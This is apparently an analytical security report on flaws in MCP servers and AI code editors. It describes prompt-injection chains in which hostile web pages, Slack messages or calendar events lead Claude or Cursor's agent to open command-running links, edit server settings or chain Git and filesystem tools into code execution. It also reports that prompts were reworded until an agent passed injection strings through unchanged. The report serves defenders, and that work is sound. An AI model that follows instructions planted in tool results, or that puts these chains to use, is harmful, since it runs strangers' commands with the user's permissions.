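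Few users would type such a value themselves. In Koi's scenario, the user asks Claude, "Where can I play paddle in Brooklyn?" Claude searches the web and reads several results, including a page the attacker controls. The attacker may have built the page to rank well or broken into a legitimate site.

The attacker's server can recognise Claude by its user agent, the name a program sends when it requests a page, and return text that human visitors never see. The text instructs Claude to open a certain address in Chrome to show the user where to play. Claude calls the extension's link tool with that address. The extension pastes it into its script, and the attacker's command runs.

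Claude's web search was the ingestion tool here, so the user did not need to connect a calendar or anything else. The extension's directory page, Anthropic's *Control Chrome*, lists ten tools, most of them for opening links, managing tabs and reading pages. The closest to an execution tool is `execute_javascript`, which runs code inside a web page, where the browser's sandbox still applies. Chrome also blocks JavaScript sent through AppleScript unless the user enables it in a developer menu, according to The Chromium Projects' *Information for Third-party Applications on Mac*. Because of the flaw, `open_url` could do more damage than `execute_javascript`.

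A user who judged the extension by its list of tools would have missed this flaw. Pluto Security's *Control Chrome* (August 2026), a risk assessment, flags `execute_javascript` for running code and `close_tab` for deleting data. It attaches no warning to `open_url`, which is reasonable, since Anthropic had repaired the flaw by then. But an assessment based on what each tool is supposed to do would have looked the same before the repair, when a user could have blocked both flagged tools and still been exposed.

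Koi's evidence is stronger for the bug than for the model's part in the attack. The web-page scenario is a simulation, and Koi gives no success rate or model version. For the attack to work, the model would have had to copy an odd-looking address exactly. It might instead have refused, or replaced the quotation mark with `%22`, the usual code for it in web addresses.

Koi does not discuss approval prompts either. If Claude Desktop had asked first, the user would have seen a link to a map with some strange text at the end. A user who had permanently allowed the link tool would not have been prompted at all. Anthropic cited this kind of standing permission in the calendar case. It is much more reasonable for opening links than for running commands.

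### Eight weeks from report to fix

Koi reported the flaws on 3 July 2025 through HackerOne, which companies use to receive vulnerability reports. Anthropic confirmed them and rated them 8.9 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, the top of the "high" band. It assessed the reports and began partial fixes between 14 July and 14 August, then released the full fix in version 0.1.9 on 28 August. Koi verified the fix on 19 September and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

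Koi published its download figure ten weeks after the fix, so it may include copies that never had the flaw. Pluto Security gives 548,330 installs for the Chrome extension alone in August 2026. Neither figure shows how many people were using a vulnerable version in the summer of 2025. Pluto also lists the extension as version 0.1.6, which is lower than the number Koi gives for the repaired version, and the reason is unclear. Koi's check is better evidence of the repair than either version number. Since extensions from Anthropic's directory update automatically by default, most affected users probably received the fix without doing anything.

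### What escaping repairs

The fix was to escape the value before putting it into the script. Escaping places a backslash before each quotation mark, which tells AppleScript to treat the mark as an ordinary character. The greeting then shows the odd name as it was typed:

```
Script:    display dialog "Hello, \" & (3 * 7) & \""
Shows:     Hello, " & (3 * 7) & "
```

The extension must also double any backslash already in the value. Otherwise an attacker could supply a backslash followed by a quotation mark. AppleScript would read the attacker's backslash and the one the extension adds to escape the quotation mark as one literal backslash, and the quotation mark would close the string.

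Developers have to do this everywhere a value enters a script, and it is easy to miss a place. In April 2026, nearly eight months after the fix, Anthropic's published sample code for a Chrome extension still inserted the number identifying a browser tab into scripts unchecked, as the developer bryan-anthropic (2026) explained in *fix(examples/chrome-applescript): sanitize tab_id to prevent AppleScript injection*. The tool's input schema declared this value to be a number, but the MCP software development kit does not enforce the declared type when the program runs, so a caller could send text containing a quotation mark. The corrected code converts the value to a number first and returns an error if it can't. A number never contains a quotation mark, so the converted value can't end the string.

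Later that day, *fix(examples/chrome-applescript): use JSON.stringify for AppleScript string interpolation* (bryan-anthropic, 2026) replaced the sample's escaping function with a standard one. The old function had missed tabs and some other control characters. The reviewer noted that the old function already handled backslashes and quotation marks, the only characters that can break out of a string, so this second change did not close a known attack route.

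The extension that Anthropic distributes may have differed from the sample. *MCPB Examples* warns developers not to rely on the samples in production, but it also offers the samples as templates. Developers who copied the code before April could have copied the flaw with it.

A more robust method is to pass the script and the value to macOS separately, so that the value never becomes part of the program's text and the developer doesn't have to remember to escape it. Parameterized database queries work the same way.

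### What escaping leaves in place

Now that the value is escaped, a quotation mark in it can no longer make the link tool run a shell command. The extension still runs without a sandbox and with the user's permissions, so another mistake of this kind could be just as serious.

Claude can still pass on whatever a page suggests. A hostile page could lead it to open a phishing site in the user's own browser. The page could also get Claude to add private details from the conversation to a web address, and opening that address would send the details to the attacker. Escaping prevents neither attack, because both use valid links.

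Escaping works the same way whatever the model decides, whereas safety inside the model itself is impossible to guarantee, according to Google's guidance for developers of browser agents (2026). But escaping only keeps a value from becoming code, and doesn't address whether the model should have made the call.

### Whether a server bug differs from an unsafe combination

Anthropic treated Koi's finding as a flaw to fix and the calendar attack as outside its threat model.

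| | Calendar attack | Web-page attack |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hostile text | Calendar event | Web page |
| Tool that ran the command | Desktop Commander's command tool | Chrome extension's link tool |
| Did the tool exceed its stated purpose? | No | Yes |
| Where a fix would go | In the host, between the calendar and the command tool | In the extension's code |
| Anthropic's response | Declined to fix it | Rated it 8.9 and fixed it |

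The distinction is useful to the people who maintain the software. A server bug is in one program, and researchers can search that program's code for such bugs automatically. Anthropic could fix this one without removing anything users need, since no one needs a link that runs a shell command. An unsafe combination, however, does not show up in any single server's code. LayerX similarly calls problems like the calendar attack "architectural rather than localized".

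People install Desktop Commander to run commands, but someone who installed the Chrome extension had no reason to expect a tool for opening links to run them. In its directory, Anthropic advises people to use only connectors from developers they trust, but it developed this one itself. Its argument that users choose their own tools and accept the risk would have been very weak here.

But Koi's attack also relied on an unsafe combination. The missing escape would have been mostly a nuisance if only the user could have supplied the address, because users can already run any command on their own computers. It became a serious vulnerability because a stranger's page could supply the address through the model. Anthropic's rating of 8.9 makes sense only if outside text can realistically reach a local tool this way, which the calendar attack also requires.

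The severity scores do not distinguish the two attacks either. Anthropic's 8.9 for the extensions is within the range that the calendar attack could reasonably receive, though the comparison is rough because Koi does not publish the individual ratings behind the 8.9. Still, both attacks begin with an ordinary request and end with a stranger's commands running under the user's account.

A host that checked where a tool's arguments came from could also have stopped both attacks. It could have held back the address from the web page in Koi's attack, even with the bug still in the extension, and the command from the calendar event in LayerX's. Koi's attack depended on both the bug and the lack of this check. Anthropic fixed only the bug, which LayerX's attack did not require.

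Anthropic's decisions are consistent if its rule is that a tool must not do more than it claims, because the link tool broke that rule and Desktop Commander did not. The rule is a fair way to judge a developer's work, but it protects users poorly when a tool's stated purpose is so broad that it covers almost anything an attacker asks for.

The reviewer of the sample code reasoned similarly about a smaller case. The new version checks that a link is a valid address, but it still accepts addresses beginning with `javascript:`, which contain code instead of a location. The reviewer saw no added risk because the extension already offers `execute_javascript`. That is sensible for the extension as a whole, but users approve tools separately, and someone who always allows links may still want Claude to ask before it runs code in a page where they are logged in. The review does not establish whether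 Chrome would run such an address sent through AppleScript. If it would, permission to open links would also be permission to run code in the browser, even without a bug in the extension.

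## File and Git servers that reach further than their descriptions say

The Chrome extension's link tool could do far more than its name suggested. Researchers have found similar gaps in two of Anthropic's reference servers, which serve as models for other developers. One reads and writes files, and the other works with Git, a program for tracking changes to source code. Both could reach files that their settings appeared to rule out.

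The operating system gives every local server the rights of the user's account, regardless of how its tools are described. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) call the resulting flaw "filesystem capability laundering" and define it with two sets. B(t) contains the files that tool t would be expected to read or write, given its description and set-up. Reach(t) contains every file that an attacker can make the tool read or write by influencing its arguments. The tool has the flaw if Reach(t) includes anything outside B(t).

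A tool for recording changes in one project, for example, doesn't need to open the login keys in the user's home folder. If a particular path in its arguments makes it open them, it does something the user did not approve.

### Flaws in the Git server

Git keeps the history of a folder of files, called a repository, in a hidden `.git` subfolder that also holds its settings. To save a change, a developer stages the file with `git add` and then commits it. `git diff` shows the differences between versions. Anthropic's server, `mcp-server-git`, offers these operations as tools, and its `--repository` option should limit them to one repository.

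In January 2026, the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in this server. Each has a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue of software flaws.

CVE-2025-68145 made the Git server's `--repository` option ineffective. According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, the server never compared the path in a tool call with the repository the user had configured, so a call could open any other repository on the computer.

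CVE-2025-68143 was in `git_init`, the tool that creates a repository. The tool accepted any folder, so a caller could turn the folder with the user's login keys into a repository, stage a key and ask for the diff, which would bring the text of the key into the conversation. Cyata notes that the key would only reach the model, so an attacker would need another tool to send it off the computer. Both flaws are examples of path traversal, in which a path leads a program outside the folder it should stay in.

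CVE-2025-68144 was an argument injection, in which a program treats a value it is given as one of its own options. Command-line programs usually treat anything that begins with a dash as an option. The `git_diff` tool took a value that should name a version to compare with and passed it to Git unchecked. A caller could instead supply the option that writes the diff to a file, and so overwrite a file of their choice. Cyata calls this deletion, but the file remains and is usually left empty, because the diff written to it is usually empty. The `git_checkout` tool also passed its arguments on unchecked, according to *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

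| Flaw | What the server accepted | Repair | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | A new repository in any folder | Removes `git_init` | 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Options in place of version names | Rejects a leading dash and confirms that the value names a real version | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Any repository on the computer | Resolves both paths and confirms that the requested one is inside the configured one | 2025.12.18 |
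| CVE-2026-27735 | Files from outside the repository | Leaves staging to Git's own program, which refuses such files | 2026.1.14 |

The version numbers are from GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package*. The government entries for the two December fixes, such as NVD's *CVE-2025-68145 Detail*, list 2025.12.17, but they predate the release.

The last flaw in the table became known after Cyata's three. The December version checked which repository a call named but not the list of files to stage. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) explains that a path containing `../`, which means "go up one folder", could bring in a file from elsewhere on the computer. A later commit and push could then send that file to an outside server.

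Cyata first reported the two path flaws on 24 June 2025. The report was marked "informative" the next day, a label that usually means no fix is needed. Cyata sent a second report on 6 July describing the argument injection and a way to run code, and Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July. Anthropic accepted the report on 10 September and committed the last fix on 17 December.

The severity scores are lower than this history might suggest. The Hacker News' *Three flaws in Anthropic MCP Git server* (2026) gives the argument injection 8.1 ("high") under CVSS version 3 but 6.4 ("medium") under version 4. The version 4 rating in NVD's entry records no damage to the server itself and treats the overwritten file as damage to another system. *GHSA-5cgr-j3jf-jw3v* (2025), an advisory in OSV's database of open-source flaws, rates the `git_init` flaw "moderate", although Cyata's route to running code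 began with it. That route also needed a second server, and an advisory normally rates one program at a time.

### Why a Git setting can start a program

Git runs other programs at certain moments, and its settings determine which ones. Examples include a text editor for describing changes and a filter that converts large files before Git stores them. A "clean" filter is a command that converts a file's contents on the way into the repository, and a "smudge" filter converts them on the way out. Another settings file, `.gitattributes`, lists which files go through which filter. Staging a file can therefore run any command that someone has entered in the settings as a clean filter.

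Other settings have the same effect. For example, `core.fsmonitor` names a program that Git runs to find out which files have changed. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) describes a resulting flaw on shared Windows computers. One user could place a Git settings file at the top of the C: drive, and when another user worked outside a repository, Git would read that file and might run the commands in it.

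Git's developers consider most of this normal. *Git vulnerability*, Barbosa's message to Git's mailing list, quotes a developer's reply to a report that editing a repository's settings could run code: "Our threat model is that the files in .git are trusted". File permissions should protect those files, and `git clone` does not copy a repository's settings, so a stranger who publishes a repository can't use them to run commands on the computers of people who clone it.

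When an MCP file server can write to `.git`, it is no longer safe to assume that the files there can be trusted, because a stranger's text may have influenced what the server wrote. File permissions don't show whether that happened.

### How the Git and filesystem servers combined

Cyata ran code by combining two servers, neither of which could do so on its own. The filesystem server can write text files but has no tool for running them. The Git server can run Git but has no tool for editing Git's settings.

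Cyata's team first tried a hook, a script that Git runs at events such as a commit. This failed because the operating system runs a hook only if the file has execute permission, which the filesystem server does not set. A filter does not need that permission because Git passes its command directly to the shell. In the working version, the Git server created a repository, the filesystem server wrote settings that defined a command as a filter, and the Git server staged a file that matched the filter. Git then ran the command with the user's permissions.

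Cyata's summary states that the flaws work "on any configuration out of the box", which is true of `git_init` and `git_diff`. The title attributes the code execution to the Git server, but running code also required a tool that could write files. Such tools are common in AI-assisted code editors. Cyata names Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, but notes that some of these paths are now more restricted. It does not report how often a hostile web page or document gets a model to make the whole series of calls.

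Removing `git_init` stopped attackers from creating a repository, but a programmer's project folder usually is one already. If the filesystem server is allowed to write anywhere in that folder, it can change the settings in `.git`, and the Git server can then stage a file there with its ordinary, permitted tool. None of the four repairs prevents this. Cyata advises users to review which servers they run together, in addition to updating.

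### Path checks that failed in the filesystem server

A few months earlier, the filesystem server had let callers reach outside its permitted folders. The user lists "allowed directories" when starting the server, which checks every path against the list. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found two ways past the check and reported both on 30 March 2025.

CVE-2025-53110 was an error in comparing names. The server tested whether the requested path began with the same characters as an allowed folder. A made-up example shows the problem:

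```
Allowed folder:  /home/ana/work
Requested file:  /home/ana/work-private/salaries.txt
Old check:       begins with "/home/ana/work", so allow it
```

The second folder is next to the first, not inside it. The attacker could reach only folders whose names started this way, so the damage depended on how the user had named their folders.

CVE-2025-53109 had no such limit. It used a symbolic link, a file that redirects any program that opens it to another location. The server checked where a link led and raised an error if the destination was outside the allowed folders. But Beber explains in *EscapeRoute* that the error was handled by code meant for files that did not exist yet. That code checked only the folder containing the link, which was allowed, so it let the request through.

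This flaw let the server read or write any file that its account could. Beber used that access to run code without Git, through a Launch Agent, a macOS settings file that starts a program when the user logs in. In his test, Claude wrote such a file through the link, and the Calculator opened at the next login. Permission to write anywhere in a user's account is therefore close to permission to run code there after a delay.

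Beber's evidence is more about the server than about outside text, because he typed the requests to Claude himself. A second account on the same computer created the link. None of the server tools he lists can create links, so an outsider would have to deliver one another way, such as in a downloaded repository, since Git can store links. Beber also reports that Claude compared the folder it had opened with the list of allowed folders and said this might be a "security vulnerability", but the server had already granted access by then.

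Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released version 2025.7.1, which fixes both flaws, on 1 July. Under the older version numbering, GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) treat 0.6.3 as fixed, whereas *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, requires 0.6.4. All three advisories treat 2025.7.1 as fixed.

### Testing thousands of servers for file disclosure

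Huang and colleagues built a system to look for the same weakness across published servers. For each suspicious tool, a language model drafted a list of the folders the tool should need. The system planted a fake credential outside those folders and then made three runs:

1. It called the tool with a path to the fake credential and no sandbox. The attack succeeded if the credential appeared in the tool's response.
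2. It made a harmless call inside a sandbox restricted to the expected folders. The tool had to work normally.
3. It repeated the attack inside the sandbox. The credential had to be absent from the response.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Server listings in nine registries | 21,097 |
| Local open-source servers the researchers tried to start | 7,222 |
| Servers that started and went on to classification | 4,806 |
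| Of these, servers with file access but no "file system" label | 787 |
| Confirmed cases after the three runs | 150 |

The 787 servers are 16.4 per cent of those classified, but that is not the share that are vulnerable. A server that stores notes for a model has to write files somewhere, and Huang and colleagues treat the mismatch only as a reason to look closer. The 150 cases don't give a vulnerability rate either. Each case combines a tool with a sandbox policy, so one server can account for several, and the researchers tested only candidates that had passed earlier filters.

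In 144 of the 150 cases, the attack needed only a plain path. The other six needed the path inside a valid document, such as a Word file. In 38 cases, the attack got past a check the developer had written. The main test was whether a planted credential appeared in the response. Fourteen cases did not meet it, and the researchers accepted them on other evidence, such as a changed file.

Attacks were counted only if the sandbox contained them in the third run, so it necessarily contained all 150. This result does not demonstrate that isolation works reliably, although Huang and colleagues present it that way. They also did not measure how accurately their system guessed which folders a tool needs. If it guessed too narrowly, some of the "violations" were legitimate.

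The researchers assumed that the model would make the harmful call and tested only what happened from that point, so the results don't show how often a hostile web page would get a model to supply the path, or whether a user would approve the call. They also did not search systematically for harmful chains of tools. They tested the two-step sequence in the Git server, staging a file and then requesting the diff, because they had specified it beforehand.

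The study's cases also include the `git_init` flaw, although the maintainers' advisory credits Yarden Porat with the first report and one of the study's authors with the patch.

### Tracing arguments to dangerous operations

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did include a model in its test. The system first uses taint analysis, which traces each tool argument through a server's code and raises an alert if the value can reach a dangerous operation without passing through a suitable check. The dangerous operations were running a shell command, opening a file and sending a web request.

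For each alert, a language model wrote four prompts meant to make an agent call the vulnerable tool with a harmful value. A second model received the prompts and acted as the agent, while monitoring code inside the server recorded what reached the dangerous operation. The system kept the most successful prompt, rewrote it and tried again.

The researchers scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had CVE numbers at the time of writing. They counted a vulnerability only if the agent called the intended tool, the attacker's value reached the operation, and the operation had an observable effect. One of the vulnerabilities was in bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop inside a container. Its file-writing tool inserted the file's path into a shell command. Nothing in the tool's description indicated that a path with the right punctuation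 could therefore start a second command with administrator rights inside the container.

At first, the agent often blocked the attack by tidying the values, without recognising that it was an attack. In a server called context-sync, the attack required a quotation mark and a semicolon in a file path, and the agent kept escaping or removing them. It passed them on only after the system reworded the prompt to present the path as a string that must not change, and the attack worked in the eighth round. Koi's web-page attack left open whether a model would copy an odd-looking address exactly. This evidence suggests that it may not the first time, but an attacker who can practise on a copy of the server may find wording that works.

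That still falls short of the calendar and web-page attacks, because Sun and colleagues let the attacker control the chat prompt itself, and a model may give those words more weight than text in a tool result. The study shows that an agent can pass a harmful value to a vulnerable tool when instructed to. It does not show whether the agent would obey the same words in a stranger's web page.

In a smaller experiment on 130 servers with known flaws, the researchers varied which model wrote the prompts and which acted as the agent. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the prompts, attacks succeeded on 83 to 88 servers across five agent models, with 83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to write the prompts, attacks succeeded on at most two servers because it refused. At least in this set-up, its safety training limited its use for writing attacks but did little to protect it as the agent.

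In the main comparison, the full system missed 10 of the 130 vulnerable servers, or 7.7 per cent. But the system itself had originally found the flaws in 67 of those servers. The researchers attribute the misses to types of flaw their system doesn't cover, so all ten should be among the other 63, which gives a miss rate of about 16 per cent for that group. The system also excludes tools designed to run commands, so it would not have flagged Desktop Commander, the command tool in the calendar attack.

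### What server authors can do

A server has to work out where a path leads, including any `../` and any links, before checking it. The server should then compare whole folder names and refuse the request if any step fails. The check must cover every argument that can become a path. Sun and colleagues found that a server called lanhu-mcp took a project number from a web address and used it, unchecked, as part of a file path. Even after a correct check, another process could replace a link in the short interval before the server opens the file.

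Many developers write their own code to keep a path inside a folder. Huang and colleagues point out that the official MCP TypeScript SDK has no built-in function for this. Adding one would spare developers from repeating the mistake made in the filesystem server.

A server that runs another program should pass the program's name and each argument as separate items in a list, so that no shell interprets the quotation marks and semicolons. This would have prevented the bytebot and context-sync flaws. It stops injection only through the shell, although Sun and colleagues consider it the strongest of the coding defences because it removes the opening for injection altogether. The Git server already passed its arguments separately, and Git still took one of them for an option, so a server must also reject values with a leading dash where it expects a name. In September 2026, nine months after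 Anthropic's fix, OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) recorded that three tools in an unrelated Git server lacked this check.

Removing a tool is sometimes simpler than checking its inputs. Anthropic's Git server was meant for existing repositories, so its maintainers could delete `git_init` instead of working out which folders it should accept.

### Why separate descriptions are not enough

None of these measures would let a user predict what two servers can do together. "Write a file" and "stage a file" are both accurate descriptions, but neither mentions running a program. To see the danger, a user would have to know that Git reads commands from a settings file, that the filesystem server can write to that file, and that staging a file runs those commands. A user with twenty tools has 190 pairs to consider, not counting longer chains.

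Descriptions are a weak guide to what even a single server can do, as with the Chrome extension's link tool. Sun and colleagues tested a Cisco scanner that uses a language model to assess servers from their tool descriptions and other metadata. It missed 95 of the 130 vulnerable servers and wrongly flagged 32 of 130 harmless ones. The comparison favours the researchers' own system because that system had supplied about half of the vulnerable servers.

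Huang and colleagues propose that each tool declare the files it needs in a new field, `fs_scope`, which the host would show to the user and enforce. The host could then detect when two servers have access to the same folder. A warning based on that overlap alone would be of little use, because a programmer who wants Claude to edit code and commit the result needs both servers in the same project. It would be better in this case for the filesystem server to refuse to write to `.git` folders or to the user's general Git settings. This rule would break Cyata's chain without affecting ordinary editing, but writing it requires knowing how Git works, and every other pair of tools would need its own rule.

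## Settings files and sign-in links that start programs

Cyata's Git attack worked because Git reads the names of other programs from a settings file. MCP hosts have a settings file like this too. For each local server, it contains the command that the host runs to start the server over the stdio transport. An entry for a note-taking server might look like this:

```
"notes": {
  "command": "python",
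  "args": ["notes_server.py"]
}
```

The host starts `python` and gives it the file name as an argument. The entry doesn't show whether the program is an MCP server, so the host has to start it and wait for a reply. If someone replaces `python` with another program on the computer, the host starts that program instead. The security company Cantina quotes this line from the notes of an MCP maintainers' meeting on 31 March 2026: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

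An attacker who can change this file therefore doesn't need a tool like Desktop Commander. A tool that edits text is enough.

### A Slack message that changed Cursor's server list

Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change files, lists its MCP servers in `mcp.json`. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes how a Slack message led the agent to add a server to that list. Abu's team, Aim Labs, named the flaw CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135).

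In the demonstration, the user had connected Cursor to Slack through an MCP server, so the agent could read Slack messages. The attacker posted a message in a public channel, written to make the agent "improve" `mcp.json`. When the user asked for a summary of their messages, the agent read the post and suggested a new entry that looked like a Slack summary tool. The entry's command only created an empty file, but the attacker could have chosen any command.

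Cursor showed the edit as a suggestion for the user to accept or reject, but it had already saved the edit to disk. It also started every new entry in `mcp.json` as soon as the entry appeared.

```
Cursor before the fix:  suggest -> save -> start program -> user decides
Safe order:             suggest -> user decides -> save -> start program
```

The editor saved suggested edits before the user approved them and started new servers automatically, so a new server's program had already run when the user decided whether to accept the edit that added it. Rejecting the edit could remove the entry but not undo what the program had done. Saving early does little harm in most files, such as a web page, because the editor restores the old text if the programmer rejects the change. Starting new servers automatically is convenient when only the user edits the list.

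Cursor could have prevented this by waiting for approval before saving the edit, or by asking before starting a new server. The second option protects against more attacks because it also covers server entries that arrive another way, such as in a project folder downloaded from a stranger.

Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day. They released it on 29 July in version 1.3, according to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Fixed Flaw Allowing Attackers to Run Commands* (2025). But Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-31649 · Cursor · Cursor* (2025) lists every version before 1.3.9 as vulnerable.

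The sources also disagree about what the flaw was. Abu describes changes to the server list in the user's home folder. Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, describes an agent that could write a sensitive MCP file without approval, and Positive Technologies adds that this was possible only if the file did not already exist. By that account, a project that already had a server list was not exposed in this way.

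Positive Technologies rates the flaw's severity at 9.8, which assumes that the attack needs no user interaction. But the user has to ask for the summary, and counting that as user interaction lowers the CVSS score to 8.8, close to the 8.6 that Abu reports.

Abu gives no success rate or model version, and Aim sells the kind of runtime protection that the post recommends. A public Slack channel is normally open only to members of a company's workspace, so the attacker would already need some access. Abu points out that the same text could arrive through issue trackers and customer support inboxes, and strangers can often write to those.

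Tenable lists a second Cursor flaw, MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136), which allowed code to run through an unverified change to the configuration. To prevent that, a host has to tie each approval to the exact command and ask again if the command changes.

The same weakness appeared in another AI code editor, Windsurf, in 2026 (CVE-2026-30615). According to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, hostile text in a web page could make Windsurf's agent register a new server, which then started without the user doing anything more. Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot all asked the user at least once before changing the settings file, so their makers did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. OX objects that users could approve the change without knowing what was in it.

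OX calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", although its own description begins with the victim copying a prompt from the attacker's website. OX also applies the label to Cursor in some summaries, which contradicts the advisory.

### Why the official software kits run any command

In April 2026, OX Security published the broader claim that the fault lay in MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code developers use to build hosts and servers. Its researchers had started with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent whose users can add a local MCP server by entering a command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that any command the researchers entered ran, even when no MCP server started. They first suspected a LangChain library that GPT Researcher uses, then traced the behaviour to the MCP SDK underneath it.

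OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the SDK runs the command and arguments a developer gives it. If this starts a working MCP server, the SDK returns a connection to it. If not, the SDK returns an error, but the command has already run.

This is safe when the developer has written the command into the application. It becomes dangerous when the application accepts the command from someone else, which OX found happening in four ways:

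| Route to the launch command | Example | What OX found |
|---|---|---|
| A settings form | LangFlow | Anyone who could reach the application could obtain a session token and add a server with any command |
| An allowed program with a risky option | Flowise | The application accepted only certain programs, but one of them, `npx`, can run any command passed to it as an argument |
| A settings file that an agent can edit | Windsurf | Text from a web page led the agent to add a server |
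| A hidden setting in a network request | Letta | The form offered only remote servers, but the application still accepted an altered request for a local one |

OX ran commands on six live services and made more than 30 disclosures, which led to at least ten CVE numbers. Most of the affected applications run on a company's servers, so an attacker would take over those machines rather than a customer's laptop.

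GPT Researcher is closer to the desktop cases. Some people run it on their own computers, and according to OX's advisory, a hostile web page could run commands on a victim's computer once opened. The page could trigger the commands through the application's interface, so the attacker did not have to manipulate a language model.

### Where the figures of 150 million and 200,000 come from

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes a supply chain with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. OX Security's report page specifies that the downloads are of the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust SDKs. The main post gives no method for the other two figures and does not explain how OX Security got from 7,000 servers to 200,000 instances.

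The page for OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* also gives inconsistent figures. It lists 150 million downloads in a heading but 50 million in the text below. It refers to "up to" 200,000 instances in one place and more than 200,000 exposed servers in another.

Even an accurate download count would be a poor measure of the danger, because an application that starts only servers its developer chose is not vulnerable to this attack. A better measure would be the number of applications that let outsiders supply the command. OX's count for LangFlow is closer to that. OX found more than 915 publicly accessible copies through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, but doesn't say that it tested each one.

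OX also placed a test entry in nine of eleven MCP registries, the catalogues where users look for servers. This is worrying, but a safer launch function in the SDKs would not change how registries check submissions.

### Whether the kit or the application should check the command

Anthropic told OX that the behaviour was "expected" and declined to change it. In the statement ITPro quotes, Anthropic said this was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". That reasoning applies when a coding agent edits a settings file and asks first, but not to LangFlow or Letta, where the command arrived through a form or a network request and no user was asked about a file.

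The better argument for Anthropic's position is that, as the security vendor Penligent points out, a local client has to start a local server before it can communicate with it. The SDK receives the command as plain text, which doesn't show whether the developer wrote it or a stranger submitted it. Programming languages' general functions for starting programs work the same way, and when an application passes them a stranger's text, researchers normally blame the application.

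A check inside the SDK would also be difficult to design. Flowise already allowed only certain programs and removed special characters, and OX got past this in one step. MCP servers commonly start through `python` or `npx`, which run other code, so an allowlist that includes these programs lets almost anything run. OX still suggests a command allowlist in the SDKs as one possible remedy, but its Flowise bypass makes that hard to defend unless the list also specifies the allowed arguments.

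OX made two more specific suggestions to Anthropic. The first was for developers to write a list of complete launch commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. This would work because an outsider could control neither the program nor its arguments, but developers can already do it without a new SDK. The second was a setting called `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, which a developer would have to switch on. The setting would warn the developer and give reviewers a phrase to search for, but it would not block an attack. Legitimate local servers would need it too, so developers might soon switch it on out of habit.

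OX's best evidence is the number of developers who made the same mistake. Its advisory lists five similar flaws that other researchers had found, including one in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing tool. A form for adding a server looks like an ordinary settings page, and a developer may not realise that it lets visitors run commands as they could in a terminal. "Developers are not security engineers," the OX researchers told ITPro, and argued that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to discover the problem. Repairs to individual applications can also be slow. OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers did not acknowledge it directly until 18 March.

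*The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, reports that Anthropic, LangChain and Microsoft all described the behaviour as intended, and attributes their argument to a wish to keep MCP flexible. Some of the vendors that rejected OX's reports said the commands ran inside a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other customers' data, but says an attacker could still use the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

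Anthropic is right that the launch function does only what it is described as doing, unlike the Chrome extension's link tool. But OX's request for a clearer warning is still reasonable, because if so many developers misuse a function in the same way, its documentation and design probably contribute to the problem. Anthropic has accepted a small part of this argument. According to ITPro, the company updated its security policy after OX's report to advise caution with stdio adapters, while still holding developers responsible for securing their code.

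### When a sign-in address becomes a command

Connecting to a remote MCP server should not let it run code on the user's computer, but two flaws in the sign-in step allowed this.

Many remote servers use OAuth, a standard that lets a user sign in on a service's own web page without giving the password to the application. The client requests the sign-in address, which the standard calls the authorization endpoint, from the server and opens it in the user's browser. A hostile server can put anything in its reply.

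The first flaw was in mcp-remote, a program that runs on the user's computer and connects a host to a remote server. The software security company JFrog (2025) lists Claude Desktop among the hosts that can use it. JFrog researcher Or Peles found that mcp-remote did not safely handle the sign-in address it received from the server. In a test, the server sent the location of Windows Calculator instead of a web address, and Calculator opened.

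An attacker could do more on Windows. SecurityBrief UK explains that mcp-remote opened the address with the `open` package, which used PowerShell, a Windows shell. PowerShell can evaluate commands embedded in text, so a specially written address could run any command the attacker chose. On macOS and Linux, an attacker could start programs but had little control over their arguments, according to SC Media.

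JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) rates the flaw, CVE-2025-6514, at 9.6 and lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected. Version 0.1.16 fixed it.

Fifteen months later, researchers disclosed a nearly identical flaw in OpenCode, an AI coding agent from the company Anomaly. OpenCode passed the server's sign-in address to the same `open` package, which inserted the address into a PowerShell command without escaping it, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026). The mistake resembles the one in Anthropic's Chrome extension. The flaw affected only Windows and the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows. On macOS and ordinary Linux, OpenCode opened the browser without a shell.

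| | mcp-remote | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | July 2025 | October 2026 |
| When the flaw could take effect | On connecting to a hostile server | When the developer started the sign-in |
| Address in the reported attack | A file location or an unrecognised address type | An ordinary HTTPS address |
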